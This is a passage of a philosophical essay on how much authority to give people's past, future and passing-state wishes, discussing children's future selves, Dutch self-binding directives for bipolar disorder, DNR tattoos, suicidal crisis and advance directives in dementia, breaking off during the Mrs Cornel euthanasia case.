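The obvious alternative is to ask the adult the child will become. Yudkowsky relies on something like this when he suggests that a 6-year-old might have to grow into an 18-year-old before choosing how to develop further, and so do parents when they promise that a child will thank them later. But the choice made for the child may produce the adult's gratitude.

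Suppose the parents of a nine-year-old, Nadia, are deciding whether to enter her for gymnastics training that would take four hours a day. If she trains, there is an 80 per cent chance that the adult Nadia will be glad she did. If she doesn't, there is an 85 per cent chance that she will be glad she was spared it, and a 15 per cent chance that she will wish she had trained. She will probably approve of whichever choice her parents make, so they can't use her later approval to decide.

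A better test is to ask how the adult would feel about a choice her parents did not make. Let $a_1$ be the chance that Nadia favours the training if she had it, and $a_0$ the chance that she favours it if she did not. The difference

$$a_1 - a_0$$

is the approval that depends on the choice itself. For the gymnastics it is 0.80 − 0.15, or 65 percentage points. For a measles vaccination the figures might be 0.97 and 0.90, a difference of only 7 points, and her parents can go ahead with a clear conscience. Later approval is most useful as evidence when the adult would give it whichever way she had grown up.

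Habit and self-justification may not explain all of the 65 points. A trained gymnast knows what it is like to land a difficult routine, while the other Nadia can only guess. But someone who gave up her childhood for a sport has a strong motive to believe it was worth it. It would help to see whether the gymnast can give reasons that impress people who never trained, although some pleasures are hard to explain to anyone who has not had them.

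We cannot calculate the difference for a life-saving treatment. If Ward had let E refuse and E had died, there would have been no adult E to ask. Only the children who received blood grow up to have an opinion, and many of them will be glad to be alive. Their approval isn't guaranteed, though, since J expected a transfusion to torment him for the rest of his life. We also don't know what E thought as an adult about the transfusions of 1990, because Ward tells us only that he refused more transfusions. He may have resented the earlier ones, or he may have been thankful that a judge made the decision for him and still felt bound to refuse when it was his.

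An extrapolation could act on what nearly all the possible adults would want instead of predicting one adult, as it could in feeding and protecting Ella. But some of the adults E might have become would have been Witnesses and others would have left the faith, so they would disagree about blood. Weighting them by likelihood would give his parents' religion most of the influence, as it did with Ella's first language. Weighting them equally would make the answer depend on how finely we divide the possibilities.

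When the adults a child might become would disagree, the extrapolation can still support leaving the choice open until the child is old enough to make it. Nolan's duty to get children to 18 does roughly this, and it is a better defence of Ward's decision than any prediction that E would be grateful. But a transfusion, like a death from refusing one, cannot be undone, and that matters if the adult is still a believer. The defence also becomes weaker as the child grows up. J was about five months from his eighteenth birthday, and nobody seems to have expected him to think differently by then.

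### What adults forget about being a child

Asking future adults has another drawback, because they tend to value what adults value. Some philosophers argue that childhood has goods of its own, which are not just preparation for later life. A seven-year-old can spend a whole morning pretending to be a horse, trust her parents completely, make a best friend in ten minutes and have no idea what anything costs. Most adults can no longer do these things and don't much want to, so they may see the hours a child loses to training or treatment as a small loss.

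The adult is also an interested party. If Nadia wins medals, she will have them as a grown woman, after enduring the sore wrists at nine. Rawls left out judgments by people who stand to gain from the answer, so we might hesitate to let the champion alone decide whether the training was worthwhile.

The point is most serious for a child who will probably not grow up. Imagine a boy of ten with a cancer that has come back twice. Another course of chemotherapy offers a 5 per cent chance of a cure and would keep him in hospital for most of the time he probably has left. He wants to go home to his dog. An extrapolation based only on the values of the adult he might become would rely on someone who has a 95 per cent chance of never existing. That adult has a real interest in the chance of a cure, but the boy's childhood will probably be his whole life, and he is the one who knows what he likes about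 it.

One reply is that children are bad judges even of what is good for their own childhoods, since many would choose to eat junk food and avoid the dentist. Researchers have probably exaggerated how bad they are. *Bodily integrity and autonomy of the youngest children* points out that the psychologist Jean Piaget thought children could not understand until about six that a quantity stays the same when its appearance changes, but researchers with better methods found this understanding in three-year-olds. The article also claims, from videos of babies' faces during puppet shows, that infants of three months think morally about justice and kindness, but facial expressions are weak evidence for that. It argues more convincingly that adults who know what a child hopes for and fears can often help her accept something she first rejected.

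It seems reasonable to give a child's present wishes the most authority over how her childhood goes, and to give the adults she might become more say over what will last. The child can decide whether her father stays in the room during an injection, but whether she has the vaccine at all is mostly a matter for those adults, since nearly all of them would want it. E's transfusion was a matter for both the boy and the adults he might become, because it determined whether he would reach adulthood and also what he would have to live with that weekend.

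## Mania, suicidal crisis and intoxication: judgments from states that pass

E held the same view about blood for years, but someone with bipolar disorder, an illness with episodes of depression and mania, may change their mind about treatment within a week and change it back a month later. Mania can feel wonderful, and people in a manic episode often sleep little, take risks and spend money they do not have. They may also refuse treatment that they would accept when well.

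Some patients try to settle the matter beforehand with a self-binding directive, an advance directive that tells doctors to follow it even if the patient objects while ill. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang.

### One directive, from signing to treatment

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with a law on self-binding directives, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, and the present rules date from 2020.

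Suppose Joost, a Dutch piano tuner, has had two manic episodes. During the second, he bought seven pianos in nine days, which took him four years to pay for. He is now well and wants to sign an advance directive. A patient must be at least 16 and draw up the directive with the clinician responsible for their care, according to a flyer from the Dutch mental health provider GGZ Oost Brabant (2024). An independent expert must also confirm that Joost understands the directive and its consequences. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) point out in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* that Dutch law requires no such check for advance directives about physical illness.

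The directive has to state when compulsory treatment should start, what it may consist of, how long it may last, whom to contact and how long the directive stays valid. Joost writes that treatment should start if he sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights and buys more than one piano in a week. He agrees to up to three weeks in hospital and to the drug that worked last time. He names his sister Anke as the contact and makes the directive valid for two years.

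Fourteen months later, Joost stops sleeping and buys three pianos between Monday and Thursday, and Anke rings his psychiatrist. Joost objects that he has never felt better, that he has a buyer in Antwerp, and that the man who signed the directive was timid.

Fivoor, another Dutch provider, describes what happens next. The clinician uses the directive to prepare a request for compulsory care, and an independent psychiatrist writes a medical statement. The public prosecutor then applies to the court, and the judge must rule within three working days. If the judge agrees, staff may treat Joost against his will. But if the prosecutor applies on a Friday, the ruling may not come until Wednesday, and Joost could buy more pianos while he waits. Van Melle and colleagues call the procedure complex and lengthy. Few people complete a directive, and doctors rarely use one to give compulsory care.

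The law gives authority to the choice Joost made when he signed the directive, because he had capacity then, and this lets doctors act early. Without a directive, they usually have to wait until there is a risk of serious harm. Social and financial damage often comes before that point, the ethicist Matthé Scholten says in a statement from Ruhr University Bochum (2023). One Dutch patient told van Melle and colleagues that admission would never have been possible under the ordinary rule, because "I just don't reach that level".

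Early in an episode, however, the patient's loss of capacity is also least clear. If Joost can still weigh up his purchases, his doctors would be overruling a capable adult, which the court refused to let C's hospital do. Some writers would apply the directive whether or not he has capacity. Others would appeal to his long-term values or treat capacity as a matter of degree.

A better defence is that Joost can choose how many mistakes to accept. Unlike an assessor using the sliding scale, he has experienced both the debts and the ward. Suppose that the signs he chose lead to full mania nine times in ten, and that on the tenth occasion he is merely cheerful and has found some cheap pianos. While he is well, he can decide whether avoiding nine disasters justifies one needless admission. If he decides it doesn't, he can raise the number of pianos required before he is admitted. This defence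 doesn't help him on the tenth occasion, when he is right to object but sounds much as he did on the other nine. He then depends on the independent psychiatrist and the judge to notice the difference.

The law also gives more force to advance consent to psychiatric treatment than to advance refusal. If Joost had written that nobody should ever treat his mania, Dutch doctors could override his refusal once he met the ordinary conditions for compulsory treatment. Most jurisdictions that recognise psychiatric directives let clinicians override the advance refusals of committed patients. Germany is an exception, and gives refusals of psychiatric treatment the same force as other refusals. Elsewhere, a patient's earlier decision has most authority when the doctors agree with it, much as English teenagers can consent to treatment but can have their refusal overridden.

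### What people with bipolar disorder think of self-binding

In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. One question asked whether it was a good idea for people to have their care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77 per cent thought it was a good idea, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent thought it was not (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*). Van Melle and colleagues report from the same survey that 69 per cent favoured such a clause in their own directive.

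The researchers analysed the reasons given by 565 respondents, 82 per cent of whom were in favour. Nearly nine in ten supporters said illness distorted their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment in time, or conceptual ones, such as greater autonomy. About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, for example that they might change their minds and forget to update the plan. Forty per cent of opponents said their thinking when unwell was valid, and the same share objected on grounds such as human rights.

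Being detained does not seem to have turned people against the idea. Of the 193 respondents who had been compulsorily detained, about 85 per cent were in favour, compared with 80 per cent of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These figures probably overstate support among everyone with the disorder. Fewer than 6 per cent of the mailing list completed the survey, and people who reject their diagnosis are unlikely to join a charity's list. The question also began with the statement that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so they were judging whether their own current views should override the views they hold when ill. The reasons respondents gave are better evidence than the percentages, because many described what had happened to them in earlier episodes.

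Gergel and colleagues use the result against the UN disability committee, which wants to abolish involuntary treatment but also supports people's right to plan ahead. Joost's directive is a plan for involuntary treatment, so the committee cannot easily hold both positions. A self-binding directive applies only to the person who signs it, so allowing such directives would not let the majority in a survey waive the rights of the minority.

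### Approval after treatment

Joost may thank his doctors when he recovers. Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London interviewed 200 newly admitted psychiatric patients in 2006 and 2007 and found that 115 lacked the capacity to make their main treatment decision. They retested the capacity of 94 of these patients at discharge or after a month, whichever came first, then asked them whether the right decisions had been made on their behalf.

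Of the 35 patients who had regained capacity, 29 (83 per cent) said yes, compared with 20 of the 49 (41 per cent) who had not regained it but could answer. Compulsory treatment made no clear difference to the answers. Among the 21 patients who had regained capacity after compulsory treatment, 19 agreed that doctors had decided for them when they needed it.

This gives some support to overruling manic patients, but the 29 people who approved after recovering are only a quarter of the original 115. In a larger British study, 40 per cent of patients thought a year later that their compulsory admission had been justified, though nobody had tested whether they had capacity when they answered.

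The comparison is also partly circular. The Maudsley researchers used the MacCAT-T, on which a patient who still denied that he was ill would tend to score badly. He would also tend to disapprove of his treatment, so some of the gap between 83 and 41 per cent may come from the way the test defines capacity.

Patients might also have said what they thought would get them home sooner. The researchers tried to prevent this by stressing that they were independent and promising that the interview would not affect treatment. Others may have found it hard to back down after weeks of argument. A patient who is grateful to feel much better may forgive a decision that was wrong when the doctors made it. Treatment can also change the values a patient uses to judge it, as it can in anorexia.

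As with Nadia's gymnastics, it helps to know the views of people who went without, and for mania we can ask them because episodes usually end. People who recover from an episode in which nobody stopped them can say whether they wish somebody had. According to Scholten, patients often regret the damage. If people are mostly glad when doctors stopped them and mostly sorry when nobody did, the approval does not depend on having had the treatment. The evidence for this is still thin, because the approval comes from 35 people and the regret from patients' and clinicians' accounts.

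Joost's directive avoids part of the gratitude problem because he approved of the treatment before he had it. Unlike many patients with anorexia, he also had settled adult values before he first became ill, so recovery returns him to an outlook that his doctors did not create.

### Two tattoos

Drunkenness looks easier to correct for than mania, because it wears off by morning and hardly anyone defends what they wanted while drunk. Two American hospitals had a harder problem when patients arrived with "DNR" tattooed on their chests. It stands for "do not resuscitate", an instruction to staff not to try to restart the patient's heart or breathing.

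Cooper and Aronowitz (2012), in *DNR Tattoos*, describe a 59-year-old man admitted to hospital for a leg amputation who had "DNR" tattooed on his chest. When staff asked about it, he said that he would want resuscitation, though not prolonged attempts. Years earlier, he had played poker while drunk with other hospital workers, and the loser had to get the tattoo. The staff suggested removing it, but he declined because he did not think anyone would take it seriously.

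The other patient, a man of 70, arrived unconscious at a Miami hospital in 2017 with no identification and a high blood alcohol level. His tattoo spelled out "do not resuscitate" in full, with "not" underlined and what looked like his signature. ECRI (2017), an American patient-safety organisation, reports that doctors could not get him alert enough to discuss his care. They first decided to ignore the tattoo, on the principle of "not choosing an irreversible path when faced with uncertainty" (quoted in AFP, *US man's tattoo leaves doctors with life-or-death dilemma*, 2017). The hospital's ethics consultants then advised them to follow it, because it most probably expressed a real preference. Social workers later found a matching official DNR order from the state. The man died without resuscitation.

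The Miami patient had been drinking when the doctors read his wish, but they couldn't tell from that what state he was in when he formed it. The other man was sober when staff read his tattoo but had been drunk when he agreed to it. A rule based on whether the patient was sober when staff read the instruction would have rejected the genuine wish and accepted the false one. The relevant state is the one in which someone forms a wish, and doctors reading it years later may have no way to find out what it was.

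Even that does not quite describe the poker player's case, because nothing suggests that he wanted to forgo resuscitation when he was drunk either. He got the tattoo because he lost a bet, so it would have been a mistake to read it as a wish at all. He also kept it for years after sobering up, so leaving an old record in place does not necessarily mean that a person still agrees with it. Joost might likewise change his mind about hospital and never tell his psychiatrist.

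A tattoo seems to show an unusually strong preference, as Smith and Lo (2012) note in *The Problem with Actually Tattooing DNR across Your Chest*, because the person has had it marked on their body. Doctors still have to consider what happens if they are wrong. Let $g$ be the probability that the tattoo is genuine, and suppose that wrongly letting someone die is $d$ times as bad as wrongly resuscitating them. Doctors should follow the tattoo only if

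$$g > d\,(1-g), \quad\text{or}\quad g > \frac{d}{1+d}.$$

If $d$ is 20, they need to be more than 95 per cent sure. In Miami, the signature and underlining made it more likely that the man meant his tattoo, and the state order made it much more likely. The ethics consultants gave their advice before anyone mentioned a matching order, and the emergency physicians' magazine ACEP Now (2018) called that advice questionable. Treating the man while staff looked for other evidence was the safer course, although if he meant the tattoo, he would have had good reason to resent the treatment.

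### Suicidal crisis

In a suicidal crisis, a person can want to die more than they have ever wanted anything, mean it completely, and later be glad to be alive. Several respondents to the Bipolar UK survey described this. One often came out of an episode "extraordinarily grateful" to have survived. But when the illness returned, the same thoughts came back, and the respondent was again convinced that these were their true desires.

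The wish to die in a suicidal crisis seems to rest on present pain and a belief that the pain will not end. The pain is real and may be extreme, which is why the wish is sincere and intense. But the belief comes from the same mood as the pain. Someone who is very depressed may remember recovering last time and still not believe they will recover again. When the mood lifts, the pain eases and the belief turns out to have been wrong, so neither reason for the wish remains.

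This makes the strength of a wish a poor guide to whether it will last. Yudkowsky's CEV looks for strong and clear wishes, so it could go badly wrong if it assessed a person during a crisis, when the wish may be both. The person can overrule the wish later only if they survive, which is a strong reason for other people to keep them safe and help with the pain first.

As with E's transfusion, only survivors can tell us they are glad, but people with recurrent episodes have judged their lives both during and after an episode more than once. The respondent who felt grateful had also repeatedly felt the opposite and could compare the two.

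Some courts distinguish a crisis from a settled wish without deciding whether anyone can have a good reason to die. Germany's constitutional court held in 2020 that people have a right to seek help to end their lives, but only if their will is free. Gloeckler and colleagues explain that the person must be well informed and free from undue pressure, the wish must be lasting, and no acute mental disorder may be influencing it. The last condition matters because a long depression can sustain a wish to die for months. The court also ruled out judging the person's motives by general values or by what is objectively rational.

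### Predicting what one will want

Milder states than mania and despair also change what people choose. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite research in which hunger and arousal reliably altered how impatient people were and how they judged risks. They also discuss present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available now. People often plan to wait for the larger of two rewards when both are far off, then take the smaller one when it becomes available.

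A simple model shows how a change of state could make someone mispredict their own choice. Suppose Ruth will be able to choose at six o'clock between €100 at once and €120 a week later. She values an immediate sum in full and multiplies a delayed one by $b$, so she waits only if

$$120\,b > 100.$$

After lunch her $b$ is 0.9. She imagines herself at six, values the €120 at 108, and predicts that she will wait. By six she is hungry and her $b$ has fallen to 0.7. The €120 is now worth only 84 to her, so she takes the €100. She has learned nothing new about the money. She had wrongly assumed that she would be as patient at six as she was after lunch.

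The research that Kanwal and Tran cite establishes that states shift choices. We can only infer that people also fail to allow for the shift, but the number of plans they make and then abandon gives this inference some support. Someone who had learned to expect the shift might write a directive like Joost's. But the model does not determine which value of $b$ is right, and after lunch Ruth misjudges what she will want at six, just as a hungry shopper misjudges how much she will want to eat tomorrow.

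### Whether calm is biased too

If calm people predict their other states badly, we might ask why a calm judgment should be the standard. Some survey respondents who opposed self-binding raised this objection. One described being happy and productive when manic and making important changes that would be impossible in hospital. Another said that what a person feels in a crisis is valid at the time.

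The objection is strongest where the calm person lacks experience. Suppose Hanna, who is expecting her first child, writes in her birth plan that she does not want an epidural, an injection that numbs the lower body. After fourteen hours of labour she asks for one. Her midwife should arrange it, because Hanna wrote the plan without knowing what this pain was like, and the pain is what she is deciding about. This holds even though the pain will pass and she may be a little disappointed with herself next week. The case would be less clear if Hanna had given birth twice before, regretted an epidural each time, and asked the midwife to hold her to the plan.

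Grief can also make people notice something they overlook when they are calm. A man whose brother has died may realise he cared about him far more than his two visits a year suggested, and resolve to see his sister every month. By the following spring he is calm again and has stopped going. It would be odd to treat the resolution as a symptom just because he made it in tears. Fear can likewise make a driver notice for the first time how fast he has been going.

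Joost's mania is different because his wish to keep buying pianos depends on a prediction that he will sell them at a profit, and his bank statements from the last episode show that this prediction was wrong. A judgment made in a passing state needs correcting when it depends on a belief that the person can later see was false, particularly if the same belief has misled them before. It is evidence when the state has shown them what an experience is like or how much something matters to them, and they still think so when they look back. A single state can produce both kinds of judgment. The pain in a suicidal crisis is good evidence that someone needs help urgently, but the conviction that nothing will ever help needs correcting.

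This way of sorting these judgments still lets the calm person decide, and calm people forget what the other state was like. Hanna may remember labour as less painful than it was, and a man who has recovered from grief may no longer understand why he was so distressed. A note or recording from the time would help, if the person agreed to it. The professionals and patients van Melle and colleagues interviewed also recommended reviewing the treatment and the directive after each episode. The survey respondent who valued mania was far more destructive when severely depressed. A directive covering only depression might suit such a person, but the respondent expected a psychiatrist to press for treating the mania too.

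Joost might find something of each kind in his own review. He agrees there was never a buyer in Antwerp. But on the second sleepless night he also called his daughter, whom he had not spoken to for six years, and he is still glad he did. He and his psychiatrist can keep the rule about pianos in the next directive without adding one about phone calls.

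## Dementia: Margo and the Dutch euthanasia case

Unlike Joost, who can review his directive after each manic episode, people with Alzheimer's disease do not recover, so nobody can ask them afterwards whether their doctors were right to follow instructions they wrote before the illness. The doctors may be treating a contented patient who once asked them to let her die.

Philosophers usually discuss this problem through the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, and an imagined advance directive. *Advance Directives* (Carter 2022) recounts how Andrew Firlik met Margo when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in what looked like random order and did not seem to remember people's names. Contrary to his first intuitions about such a life, Firlik found her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion*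 (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while she had capacity, had written a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now had an infection that antibiotics would cure. Dworkin thought her doctors should let her die, both out of respect for her autonomy and for her own good.

### The argument from autonomy

Dworkin had worked out the first half of this some years earlier in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), where he asks why we let people make choices that are bad for them. A common answer is that people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin rejects it because we also let people do things they themselves think are bad for them. Many smokers wish they didn't smoke, and a patient may give up a treatment he needs so that someone else can have it. Dworkin thinks autonomy instead protects what he calls integrity,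 which is people's ability to shape their lives according to their own values, even if some of them waste it.

This ability is broader than the decision-making capacity that courts test. A woman with dementia may understand enough to decide whether to stay at home but be unable to see that decision as part of a whole life. Dworkin does not think she regains her autonomy on her occasional lucid days if she wants something different each time.

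His argument, applied to Margo, has five premises:

1. Respect for autonomy protects a person's ability to shape her whole life by her own values.
2. The end of a life affects the shape of the whole, so a woman exercises this ability when she decides in advance how doctors should treat her in dementia.
3. Only someone who still has the ability can cancel such a decision.
4. Margo lost the ability without having changed her mind.
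5. The woman with dementia is the same person as the woman who signed the directive.

It follows that her doctors respect her autonomy by obeying the directive, even if she now wants to live.

Dworkin argues that only a capable person can cancel an earlier decision. He compares two versions of a case in which a Jehovah's Witness has refused blood transfusions in writing. In the first, the man is in his right mind when he finds that he wants to live and pleads for a transfusion. Dworkin would give it to him, even if we were sure he would be appalled tomorrow. In the second, the man pleads for blood while deranged by an accident, and he will be appalled when he recovers. Dworkin would withhold it. Since the man would regret the transfusion in both cases, Dworkin concludes that the second plea doesn't cancel the refusal because the man has lost capacity.

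But the comparison leaves out a case like Margo's, in which the patient has lost capacity and will never regret the treatment. Perhaps we withhold blood from the deranged man only because he both lacks capacity now and will regret the transfusion later. Someone can agree with Dworkin about both versions of the Witness and still think Margo should be given antibiotics.

Dworkin admits that his conclusion is harsh, since it also covers a patient who begs to live. He allows that we may be unable to refuse her, or may have other good reasons to treat her, but insists that treating her would violate her autonomy. He also limits the argument to people who made an actual decision about the situation they are now in. If relatives say that an athletic man would have hated life in a nursing home, they are offering evidence about his best interests, not his autonomy. The argument therefore doesn't support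 substituted judgment for someone like Saikewicz, or for most people with dementia.

### The argument from critical interests

Dworkin's second argument is that letting Margo die is also best for her, which may matter even to a doctor who thinks she has no autonomy left to respect. The argument relies on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, such as the pleasure of a warm room on a cold day. Critical interests are interests in one's life going well by one's own convictions. A young man who becomes a teacher because he thinks teaching is a noble profession has a critical interest in doing it well, and he may give up many pleasant evenings for it.

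Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, identifies the assumptions behind the argument. In Margo's case they come to this:

1. Critical interests matter more than experiential interests to how well a person's life goes.
2. Margo's directive expressed a critical interest in not ending her life with dementia.
3. Satisfying a critical interest can benefit someone who does not notice it, or even dislikes it.
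4. Margo can no longer form or revise critical interests, so the old one still stands.

Dworkin infers that death would be better for Margo than more years of contented dementia. He compares the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which affects the character of the whole work. If he is right, doctors never have to choose between respecting Margo and helping her.

### Whether healthy people can foresee dementia

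The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that Margo could not have known enough when she signed. Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, summarises the objection as the claim that nobody can know before dementia how it will change what they value and enjoy, or what therapies will be available by then. Dresser also doubts that most people's interests divide as neatly as Dworkin supposes, because many of us take life one day at a time. If so, Margo's present happiness deserves more weight than he gives it.

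Emily Walsh makes a newer version of the point about foresight, which Wijsbek and Nys call the response-shift problem in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (2022). Walsh regards dementia as a transformative experience, one that changes the standards by which a person judges it, as becoming a parent can. A professor may be appalled at the thought of spending her afternoons watching the *Teletubbies*, yet enjoy doing so once she has dementia.

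People misjudge illness and disability from the outside. Wijsbek and Nys give the example of people who expect life in a wheelchair to be unbearable, then find it better than they feared once they are in one. Firlik's first intuitions about Margo's life were also too pessimistic. However, Hawkins warns that Margo is not typical, since many people with Alzheimer's disease are often frightened or anxious.

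Wijsbek and Nys think a careful person can learn a good deal about dementia by watching relatives and talking to people in its early stages. They also think dementia differs from the wheelchair case, because the man in the wheelchair has weighed up his new life and changed his mind about it, which someone with severe dementia cannot do. They quote the ethicist Berghmans, who wrote that by then "you don't have enough mind left to change".

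This reply works for only some directives. Suppose Bill, a retired postman, refuses antibiotics in advance because he expects dementia to be miserable. He believes that one in five people with dementia is content, and he thinks a contented year would be as good as a miserable year would be bad, so he expects living on to do him more harm than good. If the true figure for people like him were three in five, he should expect more good than harm. His directive would then rest on a factual mistake, like Fred's belief that the diamond was in box A. His doctors could notice that he is happy even if he never reconsidered his values. A better directive would refuse antibiotics only if he had been distressed on most days for two months, because then he wouldn't have to predict how he would feel.

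Other people object to dementia itself, however it feels. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh writes that being happy with the *Teletubbies* would be the "culmination" of the horror for him, not a relief from it. Learning that many patients are content would not change his mind, because his objection does not depend on their being unhappy. He still has to explain why his horror now should outweigh the enjoyment of the man he may become.

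### Patients who can still value

Dworkin assumes that Margo's own interests are now only experiential. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenges this with accounts of real patients. According to Carter, she holds that people value something, rather than merely want it, if they think they are right to care about it, their self-respect is tied to it, and it matters to them apart from how it makes them feel. Someone can value things in this way without being able to plan a life.

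Jaworska thinks a present opinion about what matters is enough to give a patient with dementia critical interests and a claim to autonomy, with other people helping to put the patient's values into practice. For example, a retired nurse with dementia might insist on folding the towels properly, feel ashamed when she gets them wrong, and go on folding when her hands hurt. She has an opinion about what matters, even though she could not organise a laundry or say how towels fit into the story of her life.

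A defender of Dworkin could reply that these values are not really hers. Carter imagines someone who takes a hallucinogenic drug, expresses values that clash with his whole character, and would not want to be held to them afterwards. But he can disown those values once the drug wears off, and the nurse's care over towels does not clash with her past.

Jaworska's argument helps more with deciding how a patient should spend her days than with deciding whether she should live. As Hawkins points out, it leaves a conflict between two critical interests, and someone could still argue that the earlier one should take priority. The nurse has a view about towels but probably not about antibiotics, although having something to care about is some reason to go on living. It is also unclear whether Margo had values in Jaworska's sense, since painting the same picture every day could be a commitment or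 only a habit.

### Whether an old wish can still benefit someone

Hawkins argues, more radically, that past desires never settle what is good for someone now. In her example, Rupina writes a directive refusing treatment for any potentially fatal condition if she develops Alzheimer's disease. She knows that some patients are happy, but she simply dislikes the thought of a demented ending. She then develops the disease, is content most of the time and tells her carers that she is afraid of dying. Hawkins thinks that if Rupina gets pneumonia, antibiotics would be best for her, but takes no position on whether the directive should be respected anyway.

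One reason to count the old wish is that a capable adult formed it. Hawkins answers that having the right to decide does not make every decision good for the person who makes it. People often get what they carefully chose and find themselves worse off by their own standards.

Another approach treats the earlier Rupina as having interests that compete with the later Rupina's. Hawkins tests this by imagining a charity worker who must spend money on either helping a living stranger or carrying out a dead stranger's wishes. Even if the benefit were equal, the living stranger would have a far stronger claim. So an earlier self, who also no longer exists, would need much more weight than we usually give the dead. And once we divide Rupina into competing selves, it is hard to say what would be good for her overall.

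Hawkins also describes a poet who becomes a literary critic and would now be harmed if a friend published her old poems. This example is weaker because the critic changed her mind while she had full capacity. Den Hartogh compares such people to Saul, who became Paul and rejected his old values. He says dementia is different because the patient's values have only "disappeared beyond the horizon".

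Hawkins's own test, which Byers calls the non-alienness principle, is that something is good for a person only if, at the time, it improves her experience or she values it. By this test, a bank that stops a thief from emptying a man's account benefits him even if he never hears of it, because he values his savings. Rupina's death would meet neither condition. Brother Fox was in a vegetative state and could neither feel nor value anything, so the principle has the stranger implication that removing his respirator did him no good and only respect for his earlier decision could justify it.

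That drawback seems worth accepting. The last scene of a play matters to the audience, but Margo enjoys her days and no longer has any view of her life as a whole, so it is hard to see for whom her death would improve her life. Hawkins's argument is a good answer to Dworkin's claim about Margo's best interests, but it does not refute his argument from autonomy.

### Which Margo should reflect

Carter tries to replace both arguments with a single question about what the patient authentically prefers. Dworkin looks for authenticity in a coherent life, but lives change direction. For example, Carter was sure at 18 that life would be incomplete without a career in music, but later realized the band was bad. Carter instead adapts a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a preference is authentic if the person would not feel deeply alienated from it on reflection.

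Margo cannot reflect, so somebody has to do it for her, and the result depends on which Margo they imagine. Margo as she was before the illness would stand by the directive. The present Margo, if given the ability to reflect but left with her dementia and her contentment, would probably reject it. Carter chooses the present Margo, arguing that her dementia is permanent and that it is pointless to ask what she would think in impossible circumstances.

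But a Margo who has advanced dementia and can also reflect on her life is just as impossible. Carter concedes that adding the ability to reflect might revive her old worries, but sets this aside because her present behaviour shows no sign of them. Her behaviour is weak evidence, since dementia has taken away her ability to have such worries. CEV left the same choice open by not specifying which mind an AI should restore, and the word "authentic" does not settle it either.

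The approach is more useful when a directive includes reasons. Suppose Margo refused resuscitation partly because she did not want to live with dementia and partly because resuscitation can break a frail woman's ribs and is unlikely to work. Her happiness counts against the first reason but not the second, so Carter would follow the refusal. Carter therefore wants people to write down why they are refusing a treatment, which is good advice whichever theory one accepts.

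### If the patient is a different person

All of this assumes that the woman who signed the directive is the same person as the woman who now has dementia. Wijsbek and Nys call doubts about this "the someone else problem". The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a person's survival depends on psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits. On this view, if too few links connect the woman who signed to the woman with dementia, they are different people.

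If identity did not survive dementia, the directive would have no authority, because nobody may refuse life-saving treatment on a stranger's behalf. Dworkin accepts this. He describes autonomy as control over one's own life and says he would have to abandon many of his conclusions in that case. Dresser has used the same idea to argue against such directives.

The answer depends partly on how we count the links. Suppose Margo loses a thousandth of her remaining links each day. After eight years, or 2,920 days, the share left is

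$$0.999^{2920} \approx 0.05.$$

If identity requires many direct links, the woman who signed no longer exists. But on each of those days Margo keeps 99.9 per cent of her links to the day before. Parfit calls an overlapping chain of strong links psychological continuity, and by that measure someone with slowly progressing dementia could remain the same person for a long time. We need such chains to explain identity in ordinary lives too, since a woman of seventy may have few direct links to the girl she was at six.

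Wijsbek and Nys count direct links and conclude that someone with severe dementia is no longer the same person, and perhaps not a person at all. But they argue that she is still the same human being, because human beings are living organisms and an organism survives a change of personality. Otherwise, a new human being would come into existence during an illness, and a husband visiting his wife would be visiting a woman he had never married.

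The biological answer shows whose directive it is, but not how much authority it should have. A woman of seventy is the same organism she was at six, but nobody thinks the instructions she gave at six should bind her. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks we survive as long as the brain can support consciousness, but that we have less reason to care about a future stage of ourselves as our links to it weaken. Byers reports that McMahan describes someone with late-stage dementia as "barely there at all" and gives her present interests little weight. This seems to favour the directive. But if the earlier Margo has so little self-interested reason to care about the later one, it is less clear why she should decide whether the later one lives.

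### Mrs Cornel's directive

In 2012, doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in a retired Dutch schoolteacher whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. She knew a good deal about it because her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia and two of her brothers had died of the disease. She signed a directive asking for euthanasia to take place while she was still fairly aware but could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015, she changed the timing to "when I deem the time is right". *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) reports that she also added that it should happen at her request. In both versions, she wrote that she did not want to enter a nursing home for people with dementia.

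The new wording suggests that she wanted to choose the moment herself. Wijsbek and Nys instead attribute the change to a geriatrician, who had told her that the Dutch medical association required patients to confirm their wish. Her later remarks fit either reading. She told her family doctor several times that she wanted euthanasia if she had to go into a home, but she never asked him to carry it out. At home she often said that she wanted to die, "but not now".

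Mrs Cornel entered a nursing home in The Hague in March 2016. She mistook the other residents for her pupils and hit or bit the staff who intervened. At night she banged on doors, looking for her husband. She said about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Marinou Arends, the home's geriatrician, asked whether she should help her, Mrs Cornel looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Buijsen mentions other replies in the medical record to the effect that it was not bad enough yet. A doctor who saw her found her cheerful.

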